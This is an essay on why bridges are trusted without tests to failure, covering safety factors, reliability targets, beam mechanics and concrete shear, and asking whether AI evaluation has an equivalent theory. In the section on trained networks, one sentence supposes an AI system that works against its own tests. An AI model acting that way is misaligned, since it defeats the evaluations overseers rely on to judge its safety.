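# Safety factors and mechanical theory in bridges, and whether AI has an equivalent

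## Why a bridge is trusted when no one has tested it to failure

Before construction starts, structural engineers estimate what a bridge will have to carry. They use mechanics, the physics of forces and how materials respond to them, to calculate how that load will affect each part. Then they make the parts stronger than the estimate requires, by a ratio called the safety factor. Almost nobody tests a finished bridge to failure, because the test would destroy it, but the people who drive across are still right to trust it.

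Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly work in the other order, building a system through an automatic process and then testing it to find out what it does. Researchers disagree about whether such tests could ever show that a system is safe. Bridges come up in this debate because people trust them even though engineers rarely test one to failure.

### The objection from bridges

Reduced to its bones, the dispute goes like this:

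1. One serious failure refutes the claim that an AI system is safe. No number of passed tests proves the claim, because the next input may be the one on which the system fails.
2. Critics object that bridges are in the same position. A million safe crossings do not prove that the bridge will stand tomorrow, yet nobody sensible refuses to cross. An argument that condemns every bridge proves too much, so something must be wrong with it.
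3. Defenders reply that engineers never inferred a bridge's safety from crossings alone. They relied on a theory of structures, which experiments had confirmed, and on a margin for error. Without those, a bridge would deserve the same suspicion.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, predicts that AI will become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that making airliners safe took decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, but that anyone explaining how turbojets became safe would have to go deep into mechanical engineering and thermodynamics. So he concedes most of the defenders' case, at least for jets. Whether AI has, or will get, a counterpart to thermodynamics remains open. Steven Byrnes, in *Are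 there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, sides with the defenders. He argues that engineers trust a new design because they have models of how it works, and that they use tests to check the models.

All of this depends on the claim that testing alone could not have justified people's trust in bridges. We can check this claim with simple arithmetic.

### What a clean record is worth

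If every trial of a device has the same probability of failure, p, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. After n trials without a failure, the usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce that record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the largest remaining p is about 3/n.

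That figure is the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above about 3%, but can't rule out lower rates from that record alone.

The first step of the argument therefore needs a small correction. Passed tests never prove that a system will not fail, but they do support the claim that it fails rarely. Supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the number of trials grows in proportion as the rate gets smaller. Whether testing is enough depends on how rare the failures have to be.

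BSI's *EN 1990* (2002) is the British edition of the standard underlying the other Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for structural design. For structures whose failure would have medium consequences, it recommends a reliability index of at least 3.8 over 50 years. The index is roughly the gap between average strength and average load, counted in standard deviations. On a normal curve, the tail beyond 3.8 standard deviations holds about 7.2 parts in 100,000. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, described 3.8 as the "central" reference value in the second generation of the Eurocodes too, though national authorities may choose their own.

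Dividing 3 by 0.000072 gives about 41,000. To show by observation alone that a bridge design meets the target, engineers would have to build 41,000 identical copies, watch each for 50 years and see none fall.

Many bridges must meet a stricter target. Under the new rules, most bridges fall either in the normal class or in the lower tier of the high-consequence class, which includes bridges on main railway lines and those over or under major roads (Mandić Ivanković, Srbić and Hrelja Kovačević, 2025, *New Provisions for Seismic Design of Bridges*). For high consequences, BSI recommends an index of 4.3, or about 8.5 failures in a million, which raises the number of bridges that would have to be watched to roughly 350,000. The Dutch national road authority applies 4.3 to new structures over 100 years, so bridges there would have to be watched for a century (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars,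 2023, *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*).

Watching 41,000 bridges for fifty years gives about two million bridge-years, as does watching two million bridges for one year. Engineers could save time by watching more bridges for fewer years only if the risk of failure were the same every year, and it generally isn't. De Vries and colleagues calculate that a concrete bridge with no deterioration and no growth in traffic is most likely to fail early in its life, because only bridges that survived the early years reach the later ones. Rust and wear have the opposite effect, raising the risk as a bridge ages.

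Treating bridges as identical is an even bigger problem. They differ in span, soil, steel and traffic, so a new design has no record of its own. Engineers can use the record of similar bridges, but they need a theory of how structures behave to decide which differences matter, because a count of bridges still standing can't show that.

The target of 7 in 100,000 describes how rare failure should be, so one collapse does not refute it. Among 41,000 bridges that met it exactly, one would expect about three to fall. A single failure refutes safety only if safety means that failure never happens. BSI calls these probabilities notional, leaves human error out of them, and says that most of the safety factors in the code come from long building tradition. So nobody obtained the target by counting collapses, which supports the defenders, but the critics are right that the factors draw on the experience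 of generations of builders.

### One hanging cable

A steel cable with a weight hanging from it illustrates the basic terms of structural engineering. The load is what the cable must carry, which is the hanging weight plus the cable's own weight. The resistance is the most it can carry before it fails. Engineers subtract the load from the resistance, and the cable holds as long as the difference is above zero. Each way the cable can fail is a failure mode. It may snap under too much weight, rust through, crack after many small tugs, or pull out of its anchorage. For a given failure mode, the safety factor is the load that would cause failure divided by the load the cable is designed to carry.

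Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, works through an example that applies to the cable. The steel carries an average of 1 kilonewton (about the weight of a 100-kilogram mass) per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The load also averages 1 kilonewton but is much more variable, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The average strength of a one-square-millimetre cable would equal the average load, so the cable would snap about half the time. To reach an index of 3.8, the cable needs about 2.6 square millimetres. Its average strength is then about 2.6 times the average load, which is a safety factor of 2.6 against snapping.

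The calculation needs the strength of the material, the load, how much each varies, and the rule that strength grows in proportion to cross-sectional area, so nobody had to hang 41,000 cables to get the result. Breaking a few dozen samples provides much of what is needed about the material, because each broken sample gives the force at which it failed, while a cable that holds shows only that it held. However, the calculation assumes that strength and load both follow bell-shaped curves far into the tails, where a few dozen samples provide no evidence. Köhler stresses that the computed reliability is conditional on the knowledge that went into it.

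A safety factor also protects only against the failure mode it was calculated for. In a second version of the example, Köhler adds corrosion that removes an average of about one twenty-sixth of the cable's original cross-section each year. After ten years, the average factor against snapping has fallen from 2.6 to 1.6. An engineer who didn't know about corrosion would have calculated the original factor correctly, but the cable would still have failed.

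### Trained networks and their tests

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input numbers may encode a sentence or a photograph, and the output numbers a reply or a label. What the network does depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has billions of them. An automatic process called training sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but they don't choose the weights, and no drawing shows what each weight is for.

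People therefore learn what a trained network does largely by trying it. In an evaluation, testers run the model on chosen inputs and grade its outputs to learn either what it can do or what it tends to do.

In some ways networks are much easier to test than bridges. Copies of a network are identical, and 41,000 questions may take an afternoon instead of 50 years. But a bridge's target failure probability covers its whole working life, and a network may answer a million questions in a short time. If users want the chance of any disastrous answer in that million to stay below 7 in 100,000, the chance per question has to stay below about 7 in 100 billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this would require someone to grade about 41 billion answers and find no disastrous ones.

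Testing an AI model raises the separate problem of deciding what counts as a failure, which is not in doubt for the cable. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that verifying a machine learning model's safety is meaningless without an agreed safety standard for such models. A commenter replies that standards are both impossible and unnecessary for AI, and that they have not kept engineers in other fields from drifting into failure. The commenter may well be right about engineering practice, but a tester who cannot recognise a failure cannot count the failure-free trials, n, that the 3/n rule requires. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, makes perfect detection of failures a condition for any statistics of this kind.

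Ladkin also requires future inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs in the record, which is a harder condition to meet. Machine learning researchers call a systematic difference between the two distribution shift. Even a tiny difference can cause failures. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and one special combination of inputs switches that mode on. A customer whose inputs match the record, except that this combination occasionally occurs, will see failures that could not have been predicted from the record. In another case, the developers of a program assured its assessors that it did not use satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

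Byrnes illustrates the point about AI with a car that may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, at speed in cold rain. Thirty thousand laps without a failure would establish the 99.99% figure with 95% confidence, but a million more on the same track would not show how reliable the car is in the rain.

Bridges also face distribution shift, as lorries get heavier and storms eventually exceed any on record. But engineers can calculate how a stronger wind or a heavier lorry would affect a span, and the safety margin allows for some error.

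Software engineers have mostly had to work without that help. Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA about flight control and similar systems, considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would probably have to wait about 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli didn't think extrapolation could solve this problem, because physical failures follow the laws of physics, while programming errors come from human reasoning, which has no comparable laws.

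The errors of a trained network come from an automatic mathematical process rather than from either of these sources, and that process might have laws of its own. Any such laws would help with accidental and unforeseen failures, but a system that worked against its own tests would be a different problem. For accidental failures, the comparison with bridges depends on whether there is a theory of trained networks good enough to support conclusions about untested inputs. It also depends on whether anyone can define a margin for such a network, a measurable distance between the conditions in which it works and those in which it fails.

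## How mechanics carries a test result to an untested structure

Bridge engineers can pull a strip of steel apart in a laboratory and use mechanical theory to calculate from the result how much load an untested bridge of quite different shape and size will carry. Some steps in the calculation are much more reliable than others, and the method works far better for some failure modes than for others.

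### From a steel strip to a beam

A steelworks tests its steel by clamping both ends of a small strip in a machine and pulling. The stress is the force divided by the strip's cross-sectional area, measured in newtons per square millimetre, or megapascals (MPa). At low stress, the strip springs back when the machine releases it. The stress at which the strip starts to stretch permanently is called the yield strength, which is 275 MPa for one common structural steel.

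Suppose a beam of this steel rests on two supports 6 metres apart and carries 40 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of 4 tonnes, at its middle. Its own weight is small enough to ignore for now. Engineers can work out whether it will yield in four steps:

1. The beam stays still, so the upward forces on it must equal the downward ones. By symmetry, each support pushes up with 20 kN.
2. Imagine cutting the beam at the middle and keeping the left half. The support, 3 metres from the cut, pushes up with 20 kN and would swing the half round if nothing resisted. The forces inside the beam at the cut must therefore supply an opposite turning effect of 20 × 3 = 60 kN·m, which engineers call the bending moment. For any load P at the middle of a span L, it is (P/2) × (L/2), or PL/4.
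3. The bending squeezes the top of the beam and stretches the bottom. The stress is greatest at the top and bottom surfaces, where it equals the bending moment divided by the section modulus, a number that depends only on the size and shape of the cross-section. If the section modulus is 500 cm³, the stress is 60,000,000 N·mm ÷ 500,000 mm³ = 120 MPa.
4. Since 120 MPa is less than 275 MPa, the beam does not yield. The safety factor against yielding is 275/120, or about 2.3, so yielding would start at a load of about 92 kN.

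*Plastic Analysis* (Caprani, 2008) derives the section modulus of a rectangular beam of width b and depth d from the stresses inside it. The stress rises in a straight line from zero at mid-depth to σ at the top and bottom surfaces. The top half therefore pushes with an average stress of σ/2 over an area of bd/2, which makes a force of σbd/4, and the bottom half pulls equally hard. These two forces act 2d/3 apart, so their turning effect is σbd²/6. Dividing this by σ gives the section modulus, bd²/6. The beam's strength in bending is therefore proportional to its width and to the square of its depth, so doubling the depth quadruples the strength.

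A beam can carry more load after its surface begins to yield. As the load rises, the yielded zone spreads inwards until it fills the whole cross-section. The beam then folds at that point as if it had a stiff hinge there. According to Caprani, a rectangular section can carry 50% more load at this stage than at first yield, and a steel I-beam 12% to 15% more. An I-beam in the example would collapse at roughly 103 to 105 kN.

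The balance of forces is the most reliable of the four steps. It follows from Newton's laws and holds for steel, stone or paper at any size, whether or not anyone has built a similar structure.

The straight line of stress is an approximation that assumes a flat slice through the beam stays flat when the beam bends, and that stress is proportional to stretch. Bentz's *Summary of Development and Use of CSA 2004 Shear Design Provisions* traces the flat-slice rule to Robert Hooke in 1678 and reports almost worldwide agreement on using it to design concrete against bending. The rule works well for long, slender beams and poorly for stubby ones. The sharp change from springy to yielding behaviour is also an approximation, since no real steel behaves exactly like that.

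The yield strength, the dimensions and the load are measurements or estimates, and errors in them cause errors in the calculated result. If the true yield strength is 10% lower than the measured one, the beam will yield at a load 10% lower than calculated. Yield strength can vary even within one piece of steel. *Steel Design and Reliability Using Eurocode 3* (Byfield, 1996) reports a yield strength of 310 MPa in the horizontal plates of an I-beam and 333 MPa in the vertical plate joining them.

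### Why a large copy of a safe beam may fail

Doubling every dimension of a beam multiplies its weight by eight but its cross-sectional area by only four. The larger beam's own weight therefore puts more stress on its material. Galileo made this argument in 1638 and pointed out that large animals need disproportionately thick bones for the same reason.

Suppose the 6-metre beam weighs 0.4 kN per metre, or 2.4 kN in all. A weight W spread evenly along a span L causes a bending moment of WL/8 at the middle, so the beam's own weight causes a moment of 1.8 kN·m there. Dividing this by the section modulus gives a stress of 3.6 MPa, only 3% of the stress from the 40 kN load.

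If the beam is made s times larger in every direction, its weight grows as s³ and its span as s, so the bending moment from its own weight grows as s⁴. The section modulus grows as s³, so the stress from the beam's own weight grows in proportion to s. At ten times the size, this stress is 36 MPa. At about 76 times, when the beam is some 460 metres long, it reaches 275 MPa and the beam yields under its own weight alone.

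A beam scaled up by a factor of s can carry s² times the applied load at the same stress of 120 MPa. The tenfold copy therefore carries 4,000 kN, a hundred times as much as the original, although it weighs a thousand times as much. Its own weight brings the total stress to 156 MPa, so its safety factor against yielding is about 1.8, down from 2.2 for the original.

Engineers who know how the small beam works can calculate all of this in a few lines, and they can also tell when size makes no difference. According to Heyman's *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings* (2018), a semicircular stone arch carrying only its own weight needs a ring of stones a little thicker than 10% of its radius. The requirement is purely geometrical because the stresses in such an arch are usually far too low to crush the stone. Builders could therefore copy an arch's proportions in a bigger one fairly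 safely, even without a theory to explain why.

### A table with one short leg

The beam was an easy case because the balance of forces alone determined what each support carried. Most real structures have more supports or members than they need to stand, so many sets of internal forces could balance the same load.

Heyman illustrates the problem with a four-legged table. The upward forces must add up to the load, and the table must not tip in either of two directions, which gives three equations for four unknown leg forces. Engineers can add equations for how much the legs and the floor compress, and solve them by computer. But the solution usually assumes that all four legs touch the floor, and on a hard floor, a leg that is a fraction of a millimetre short carries no load.

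A stiff square table carries a load of 1,000 newtons (N) at its centre. Its legs are ductile, and each yields at 300 N. If the legs share the load equally, each carries 250 N. If one leg is short, it carries nothing, and neither does the leg diagonally opposite, because any force there would tip the table. The other two legs would have to carry 500 N each, well above the 300 N at which they yield.

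Serban (2013), in *Design Calculations & Real Behaviour (Hambly's Paradox)*, works through the same problem for a man weighing 600 N on a stool. If the stool has three legs, each carries 200 N, but if it has four, two may carry 300 N each. The paradox, named after the engineer Edmund Hambly, is that adding a leg increases the force each leg may have to bear.

The table with ductile legs still stands. Suppose someone adds the load gradually. When it reaches 600 N, the two legs in contact yield at 300 N each. They keep carrying 300 N each as they shorten, and the tabletop sinks until the short leg touches the floor. The short leg and the one opposite it then carry the remaining 400 N, 200 N each.

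So the legs carry 300, 300, 200 and 200 N rather than 250 N each. A different floor would produce different forces. But diagonally opposite legs must carry equal forces, and no leg can carry more than 300 N, so every leg must carry between 200 and 300 N. The engineer doesn't need to know the exact forces, only that some set of forces, such as 250 N in each leg, balances the load without exceeding the strength of any leg.

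A ductile structure will not collapse under a load if some set of internal forces balances the load and nowhere exceeds the structure's strength. Engineers call this the lower-bound theorem, or the safe theorem.

The proof compares two amounts of work. Suppose the structure would collapse at a load P꜀. As it starts to collapse, the load moves down a small distance δ, and each yielding part i deforms by an amount eᵢ while still carrying its full yield force Yᵢ. The work done by the load equals the energy that the yielding parts absorb:

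P꜀ × δ = sum of (Yᵢ × eᵢ)

The engineer has found some other set of forces, Fᵢ, that balances the design load P. A set of forces in balance does no net work in any small movement, including this one, so

P × δ = sum of (Fᵢ × eᵢ)

No Fᵢ exceeds the matching Yᵢ, so the second sum cannot exceed the first. Therefore P cannot exceed P꜀, which means the design load is no greater than the load that would cause collapse. For the table to sink one more millimetre with every leg yielding, the legs would have to absorb 4 × 300 × 0.001 = 1.2 joules. A load of 1,000 N supplies only 1.0 joule by falling that far, so it would take 1,200 N to bring the table down.

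Neither equation contains the gap under the short leg. Caprani lists the general result that the collapse load does not depend on stresses already in the structure. Caprani also gives an example in which the theorem provides a useful but cautious estimate. A one-metre beam is fixed in a wall at one end and rests on a prop at the other, with a load at the middle. The standard calculation, which assumes that nothing yields, gives forces that stay within the beam's full bending strength up to 48 kN, but the beam collapses at 54 kN. An engineer who relied on this calculation would be wrong about the forces near collapse but would still be on the safe side, underestimating the strength by 11%.

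The proof assumes that every yielding part keeps carrying its full force while it deforms, which brittle parts don't do. If the table's legs were glass rods that broke at 300 N, the two legs in contact would snap when the load reached 600 N. The other two would then take the whole load and snap too. The forces could balance with 250 N in each leg, but the legs could not deform enough to reach that balance. Heyman excludes glass and cast iron from the theory for this reason.

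The proof also fails if a leg buckles. A slender leg under compression can bow sideways, and the further it bows, the less it can carry. The forces that balanced on the straight leg may not balance on the bent one. Even a leg made of perfectly ductile steel can therefore fail in a way the theorem does not cover, so engineers have to rule out buckling with a separate calculation.

Serban tried the experiment with legs of rolled paper under a metal tray, adding water half a litre at a time. The three-legged version held 8 litres and the four-legged one only 7. Serban attributed the result to the brittleness of paper, though the legs also buckled near the top. With only one home-made specimen of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, but the theory does predict a difference in this direction for legs that cannot yield.

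Measurements on real buildings support the theory more strongly. In the 1930s, a committee set up by the British steel industry measured the stresses in new London office blocks. Heyman recalls in his memoir *Skeletons* that the measurements bore almost no relation to the designers' calculated values. Column footings had settled by a few millimetres, and bolted joints had introduced stresses that nobody had allowed for. Yet when the German engineer Hermann Maier-Leibnitz loaded steel beams until they collapsed, the collapse loads were almost exactly repeatable, however roughly the supports had been set. Accidents of construction therefore change the stresses in a frame but have little effect on its strength.

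John Baker, who had done most of the committee's work, used this in the Second World War to design an indoor air-raid shelter, a steel frame the size of a dining table. He estimated the energy that a collapsing house would release and chose steel that would absorb it by bending, with the frame squashing down by no more than 12 inches. Families received more than a million of these shelters. Baker did not need to know the forces in any particular shelter as the house fell on it.

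### How well the predictions match

Engineers check a theory of strength by loading specimens until they fail and dividing the measured strength by the predicted one. An average ratio well above or below 1 means the theory is biased, and a wide spread in the ratios means it has missed something that matters. Writers of design codes use both the average and the spread when they set safety factors.

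Byfield did this for steel I-beams in bending. The design formula multiplies the steel's yield strength by the plastic section modulus, which applies when the whole cross-section has yielded. For one beam, this gave 310 MPa × 228.6 cm³ = 70.9 kN·m. In the test, the beam reached 79.9 kN·m, or 1.13 times the prediction.

Across 20 beams of two shapes, the ratio of measured to predicted strength averaged 1.138, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Every beam was stronger than predicted, by at least about 6%. *Derivation of strain hardening factor from mill tests* (Byfield and Dhanalakshmi, 2002) reports an average excess of 18% in bending tests. The formula errs on the safe side because it leaves out the fact that steel gets somewhat stronger as it stretches beyond yield.

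These results cover only one failure mode, bending. Byfield fitted rollers to stop the beams from buckling sideways and steel plates to stop them from crushing at the supports, because the formula applies only when neither happens. Byfield also found very little test data on such beams, though they are among the most common parts in construction. He concluded that engineers had derived the Eurocode's safety factor for them from measured materials and dimensions, without any beam tests. The engineers had trusted the mechanics, and for bending they turned out to be right.

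A few engineers have tested entire bridges to failure. *Failure tests on concrete bridges* reviews 40 such tests on 30 bridges and finds that traditional calculations generally underestimated what the bridges could carry. That is reassuring about safety, but a calculation can be safe on average and still be inaccurate. For decades, the calculation for shear in concrete was inaccurate, and for large members it was also unsafe.

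### Shear in deep concrete beams

Shear is the tendency of one part of a beam to slide past the part next to it. Concrete is weak in tension, so builders put steel bars along the bottom of a concrete beam, where bending stretches it. Shear can still open a diagonal crack through the concrete above the bars. Vertical steel bars called stirrups hold such a crack together, but builders often leave them out of thick slabs and foundations to save work. Without stirrups, a beam or slab depends heavily on the crack's two rough faces gripping each other through the stones in the concrete.

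The American Concrete Institute (ACI), whose code guides designers in the United States, adopted a formula for shear strength in 1963 and kept it essentially unchanged until 2019. The formula was fitted to a large set of tests, but the specimens averaged only 340 millimetres in depth, measured from the top of the beam to the steel bars (Collins, Quach and Bentz, *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, 2020). Designers later used the formula for foundations several metres thick, a clear case of distribution shift.

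Collins and colleagues built a beam 4 metres deep, 19 metres long between supports and only 25 centimetres wide, to represent a strip cut from a very thick slab. They left the stirrups out of the longer part of the span and loaded the beam with a hydraulic jack. The 2014 American formula predicted failure at a jack load of 2,615 kN. The Canadian code, which accounts for size, predicted 675 kN. The beam failed at 685 kN. Before failing, it had sagged by less than a centimetre, so nobody in a real building would have noticed anything wrong.

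Before the test, the Toronto group invited engineers to predict the result. Half of the 66 entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

A 300-millimetre beam of the same concrete had nearly the same proportions in side view, but the large beam weighed 210 times as much. The large beam's own weight supplied 27% of the shear force at the point where it failed, compared with about 1% in the small one. This is Galileo's effect, and any engineer would have allowed for it. But the concrete also became weaker in shear. The small beam failed at an average of 1.03 MPa and the large one at 0.365 MPa, a drop that engineers call the size effect and that ordinary strength theory doesn't predict.

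The tests at Toronto now run from beams 11 centimetres deep to the 4-metre one. For a selection without stirrups, Collins and colleagues report these ratios of measured to predicted strength:

| Depth to the steel bars | American formula (2014) | Canadian formula (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 m | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 0.26 m | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 0.93 m | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 1.40 m | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 1.89 m | 0.47 | 0.98 |
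| 3.84 m | 0.38 | 1.01 |

The ratios are for total shear force, including the shear from the beam's own weight, so the American formula's error for the deepest beam looks smaller here than in the jack loads. The American formula was quite good for beams about as deep as the original specimens, so more tests at that depth would have confirmed it without revealing the problem. Across all 20 specimens, including five with stirrups, the standard deviation of the ratio was 29% of its average for the American formula and 8.7% for the Canadian one. The equivalent figure in Byfield's bending tests was about 3%, although those beams varied much less in size.

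Collins and colleagues attribute the size effect to crack width. Cracks in deeper beams are further apart, so each one opens wider, and the faces of a wide crack grip each other less well. Just before failure, the widest crack was 0.2 millimetres across in the small beam and 0.9 millimetres in the large one.

Zdeněk Bažant, an engineer at Northwestern University, explains it by energy. When a crack grows, the concrete around it relaxes and releases stored energy, and the crack uses up energy in breaking new material. In beams of the same shape, the area that relaxes grows with the square of the depth, but the length of the crack grows only in proportion to the depth. At the same stress, a deeper beam therefore has more energy to drive each millimetre of crack, and the crack runs at a lower stress. Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*,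 give the resulting law as

V/V₀ = 1/√(1 + d/d₀)

Here V is the shear strength of a beam of depth d, V₀ is what that strength would be without a size effect, and d₀ is a constant fitted to tests. When d is much smaller than d₀, V/V₀ is close to 1, which helps to explain why small specimens did not reveal the effect. When d is much larger than d₀, quadrupling the depth halves the stress at failure.

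The Canadian formula was about 1% off for the 4-metre beam, but one close match is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues, who include Bažant, make this point about a similar contest at Berkeley in 2021, where the best of 59 entrants came within 2.7% of the failure load of a beam 3.56 metres deep. The organisers gave entrants the required compressive strength of the concrete, but not its tensile strength or the energy needed to crack it. Computer simulations that kept the compressive strength the same but used three realistic sets of values for the two missing properties gave failure loads of 511, 673 and 884 kN. From the scatter in earlier tests, Xu and colleagues estimate the chance of such a close prediction at about 0.9%, and they compare the contest to a lottery.

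If each of the 59 entrants had an independent 0.9% chance of coming so close by luck, the chance that at least one would do so was about 41%, so one such match would not be very surprising. The Canadian formula has better support than a single match because it agrees with the whole Toronto test series, across a 35-fold range of depths, though the same research group ran the tests and developed the theory.

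The choice of explanation matters most for beams deeper than any yet tested. Doubling the depth from 4 metres to 8, other things being equal, reduces the shear stress at failure by about 45% under the Canadian formula, but by about 28% under Bažant's law with the constant that Xu and colleagues' figures imply. Both formulas can fit the existing tests reasonably well and still give different results for a deeper beam. ACI added a size effect based on Bažant's law to its code in 2019. Its formula is now safe for the Toronto beam but inaccurate, giving 394 kN, 42% below the measured load.

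Other disputes about shear remain open. Collins and colleagues note that national codes can differ by a factor of three on the shear strength of the same thick slab, though their predictions for bending are almost identical. Liu counted more than seventy models of shear strength for beams that are short compared with their depth, and checked ten of them against 574 tests.

Designers can avoid much of the problem by including stirrups. Collins and colleagues had put a modest number in the shorter part of their 4-metre beam. After repairing the part that failed, they loaded the beam again, and it carried 2,161 kN, about three times as much as in the first test, partly because the part with stirrups was shorter. It also sagged nearly three times as far before it failed. The old American formula and the Canadian one both predicted its shear strength to within about 12%, because stirrups largely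 suppress the size effect, which the two formulas treat differently.

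## What can be inferred about conditions between the tested ones

Engineers who have seen a beam hold 30 kN and then 40 kN don't worry about 35 kN, but a programmer who has seen a program work on the inputs 30 and 40 has much less reason to be sure it will work on 35.

### Parnas on hidden surprises

In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. He thought nobody would ever be able to trust the software. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that traditional engineering, by contrast, deals mostly with systems described by continuous functions, in which a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the output. Such systems, he wrote, contain "no hidden surprises" as long as every component stays within its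 normal operating range, which tests can confirm.

A program moves between separate states, and neighbouring states need not resemble each other. Devices with separate states existed before computers, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have a vast number of states, but they consist of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software also has a vast number of states, but very little repetition. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

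In February 2007, the computers on F-22 fighter aircraft crashed at the International Date Line. Bushnell (2011), in *Continuity Analysis of Floating Point Software*, sketches the fault as a check on whether the longitude had changed by more than one degree since the last reading. At the date line, longitude jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west, so neighbouring points on the globe were 360 degrees apart in the program. Flights elsewhere would not have revealed the problem, however many there were.

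The condition about operating range also matters for structures. The four-metre concrete beam at Toronto sagged by less than a centimetre before it failed in shear. Its sag could grow smoothly with the load right up to the failure, so nobody could have worked out where the operating range ended from continuity alone.

### How close together the tests must be

Dick Hamlet, a researcher in software testing, pointed out in 2002 that continuity is too weak to support conclusions about untested inputs. A continuous function has no jumps, but it can be zero at 30 and 40 and reach a million at 35. When Parnas wrote that small changes in input cause "correspondingly small" changes in output, he was also assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change.

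That limit is a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × |x − y|

Suppose a system is safe when its output f is at or below a limit C, and testers have tried inputs spaced Δ apart. Any untested input x between them is within Δ/2 of some tested input t, so f(x) can exceed f(t) by at most KΔ/2. If every measured output is at least KΔ/2 below C, every untested input in the range is also safe.

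A 40 kN load at the middle of the 6-metre steel beam from the previous section caused a stress of 120 MPa. Each kilonewton therefore adds 3 MPa, so K is 3. With tests every 10 kN, the necessary safety margin, KΔ/2, is 15 MPa. The steel yields at 275 MPa, so every measured stress must be 260 MPa or less to rule out yielding between tests. Tests up to 80 kN would meet this limit, because they would give at most 240 MPa. Testing every 5 kN would halve the margin.

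The tests can't give the value of K, because two measurements give only the average slope between them, and the function might be far steeper over part of the gap. Here K came from the formulas for the bending moment and the section modulus. The defenders' point about bridges therefore holds even for a gap of 5 kN, because the tests support a conclusion about the untested loads only when combined with a theory.

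### When there are many inputs

Most systems have more than one input. Testing 10 values of one input takes 10 tests, but testing every combination of 10 values for each of 100 inputs takes 10¹⁰⁰ tests. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶.

Even running all 10¹⁰⁰ tests would leave larger gaps than with fewer inputs. With two inputs, the center of a square of four tests is about 0.7Δ from the nearest test. With 100 inputs, the corresponding distance is 5Δ, measured in a straight line through all 100 dimensions. The measured outputs would then have to stay 5KΔ below the limit, ten times the margin needed with one input.

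Engineers can largely infer how a beam will behave between tested conditions. They know from mechanics that its stress depends on a few quantities, such as the load, the span and the section modulus, so they don't need to test whether paint colour matters. Stress also rises steadily with a load at the middle, so a beam that carries 80 kN there without yielding will carry any lighter load in the same place.

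Software engineers can use the same shortcut when they can prove that a program's output never falls as its input rises. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra did this for the code in a smart sensor in *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* (2013). The proof replaces the Lipschitz bound, because the output between two tested inputs must lie between the two tested outputs. If testers choose inputs whose correct outputs are evenly spaced, 5 correct results guarantee that the error never exceeds 25% of the full scale, and 101 guarantee that it never exceeds 1%.

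The shortcut requires many more tests as the number of inputs grows. If one input takes k tests, Bishop and colleagues estimate that n inputs take about (nk)ⁿ. With k = 101, that is roughly 41,000 tests for two inputs and 28 million for three. If the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each input, two inputs need only 2k − 1 tests, or 201.

Stresses in a beam add up as long as nothing yields, so engineers can work out the effect of each lorry separately and add the results. On a bridge with several spans, a lorry on one span can reduce the bending in the next, so the heaviest total load isn't always the worst. Designers therefore check several arrangements of traffic, and they can calculate which ones are bad because they know how much each load contributes.

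### Two replies on behalf of software

DeMillo and Lipton (1991) challenged Parnas's claim that software is discontinuous. In *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, they proved that for any program, described as a rule for moving from one state to the next, there is a smooth function that agrees with it on every legal state and is no more complex. They suggested that software engineers could, in principle, use the mathematics of continuous functions.

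The proof is correct, but it doesn't help testers much. A program's legal states are like separate dots on a graph, and one can always draw a smooth curve through separate dots. If the program returns 0 for the input 1,000,000 and 500 for 1,000,001, the curve climbs by 500 between them. Someone who has tested only the lower input has learned nothing about the upper one. Testers need a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and smoothness alone doesn't give them one.

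A referee of DeMillo and Lipton's paper objected that the real discontinuity lies in the code, where a small edit can completely change a program's behaviour. DeMillo and Lipton replied that this idea was vague. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, accepted their theorem but thought that a better measure than discontinuity could make the referee's idea precise. Trained networks differ from ordinary programs in how they respond to small changes. Training works by making small changes to the weights, which would fail if such changes usually had drastic effects.

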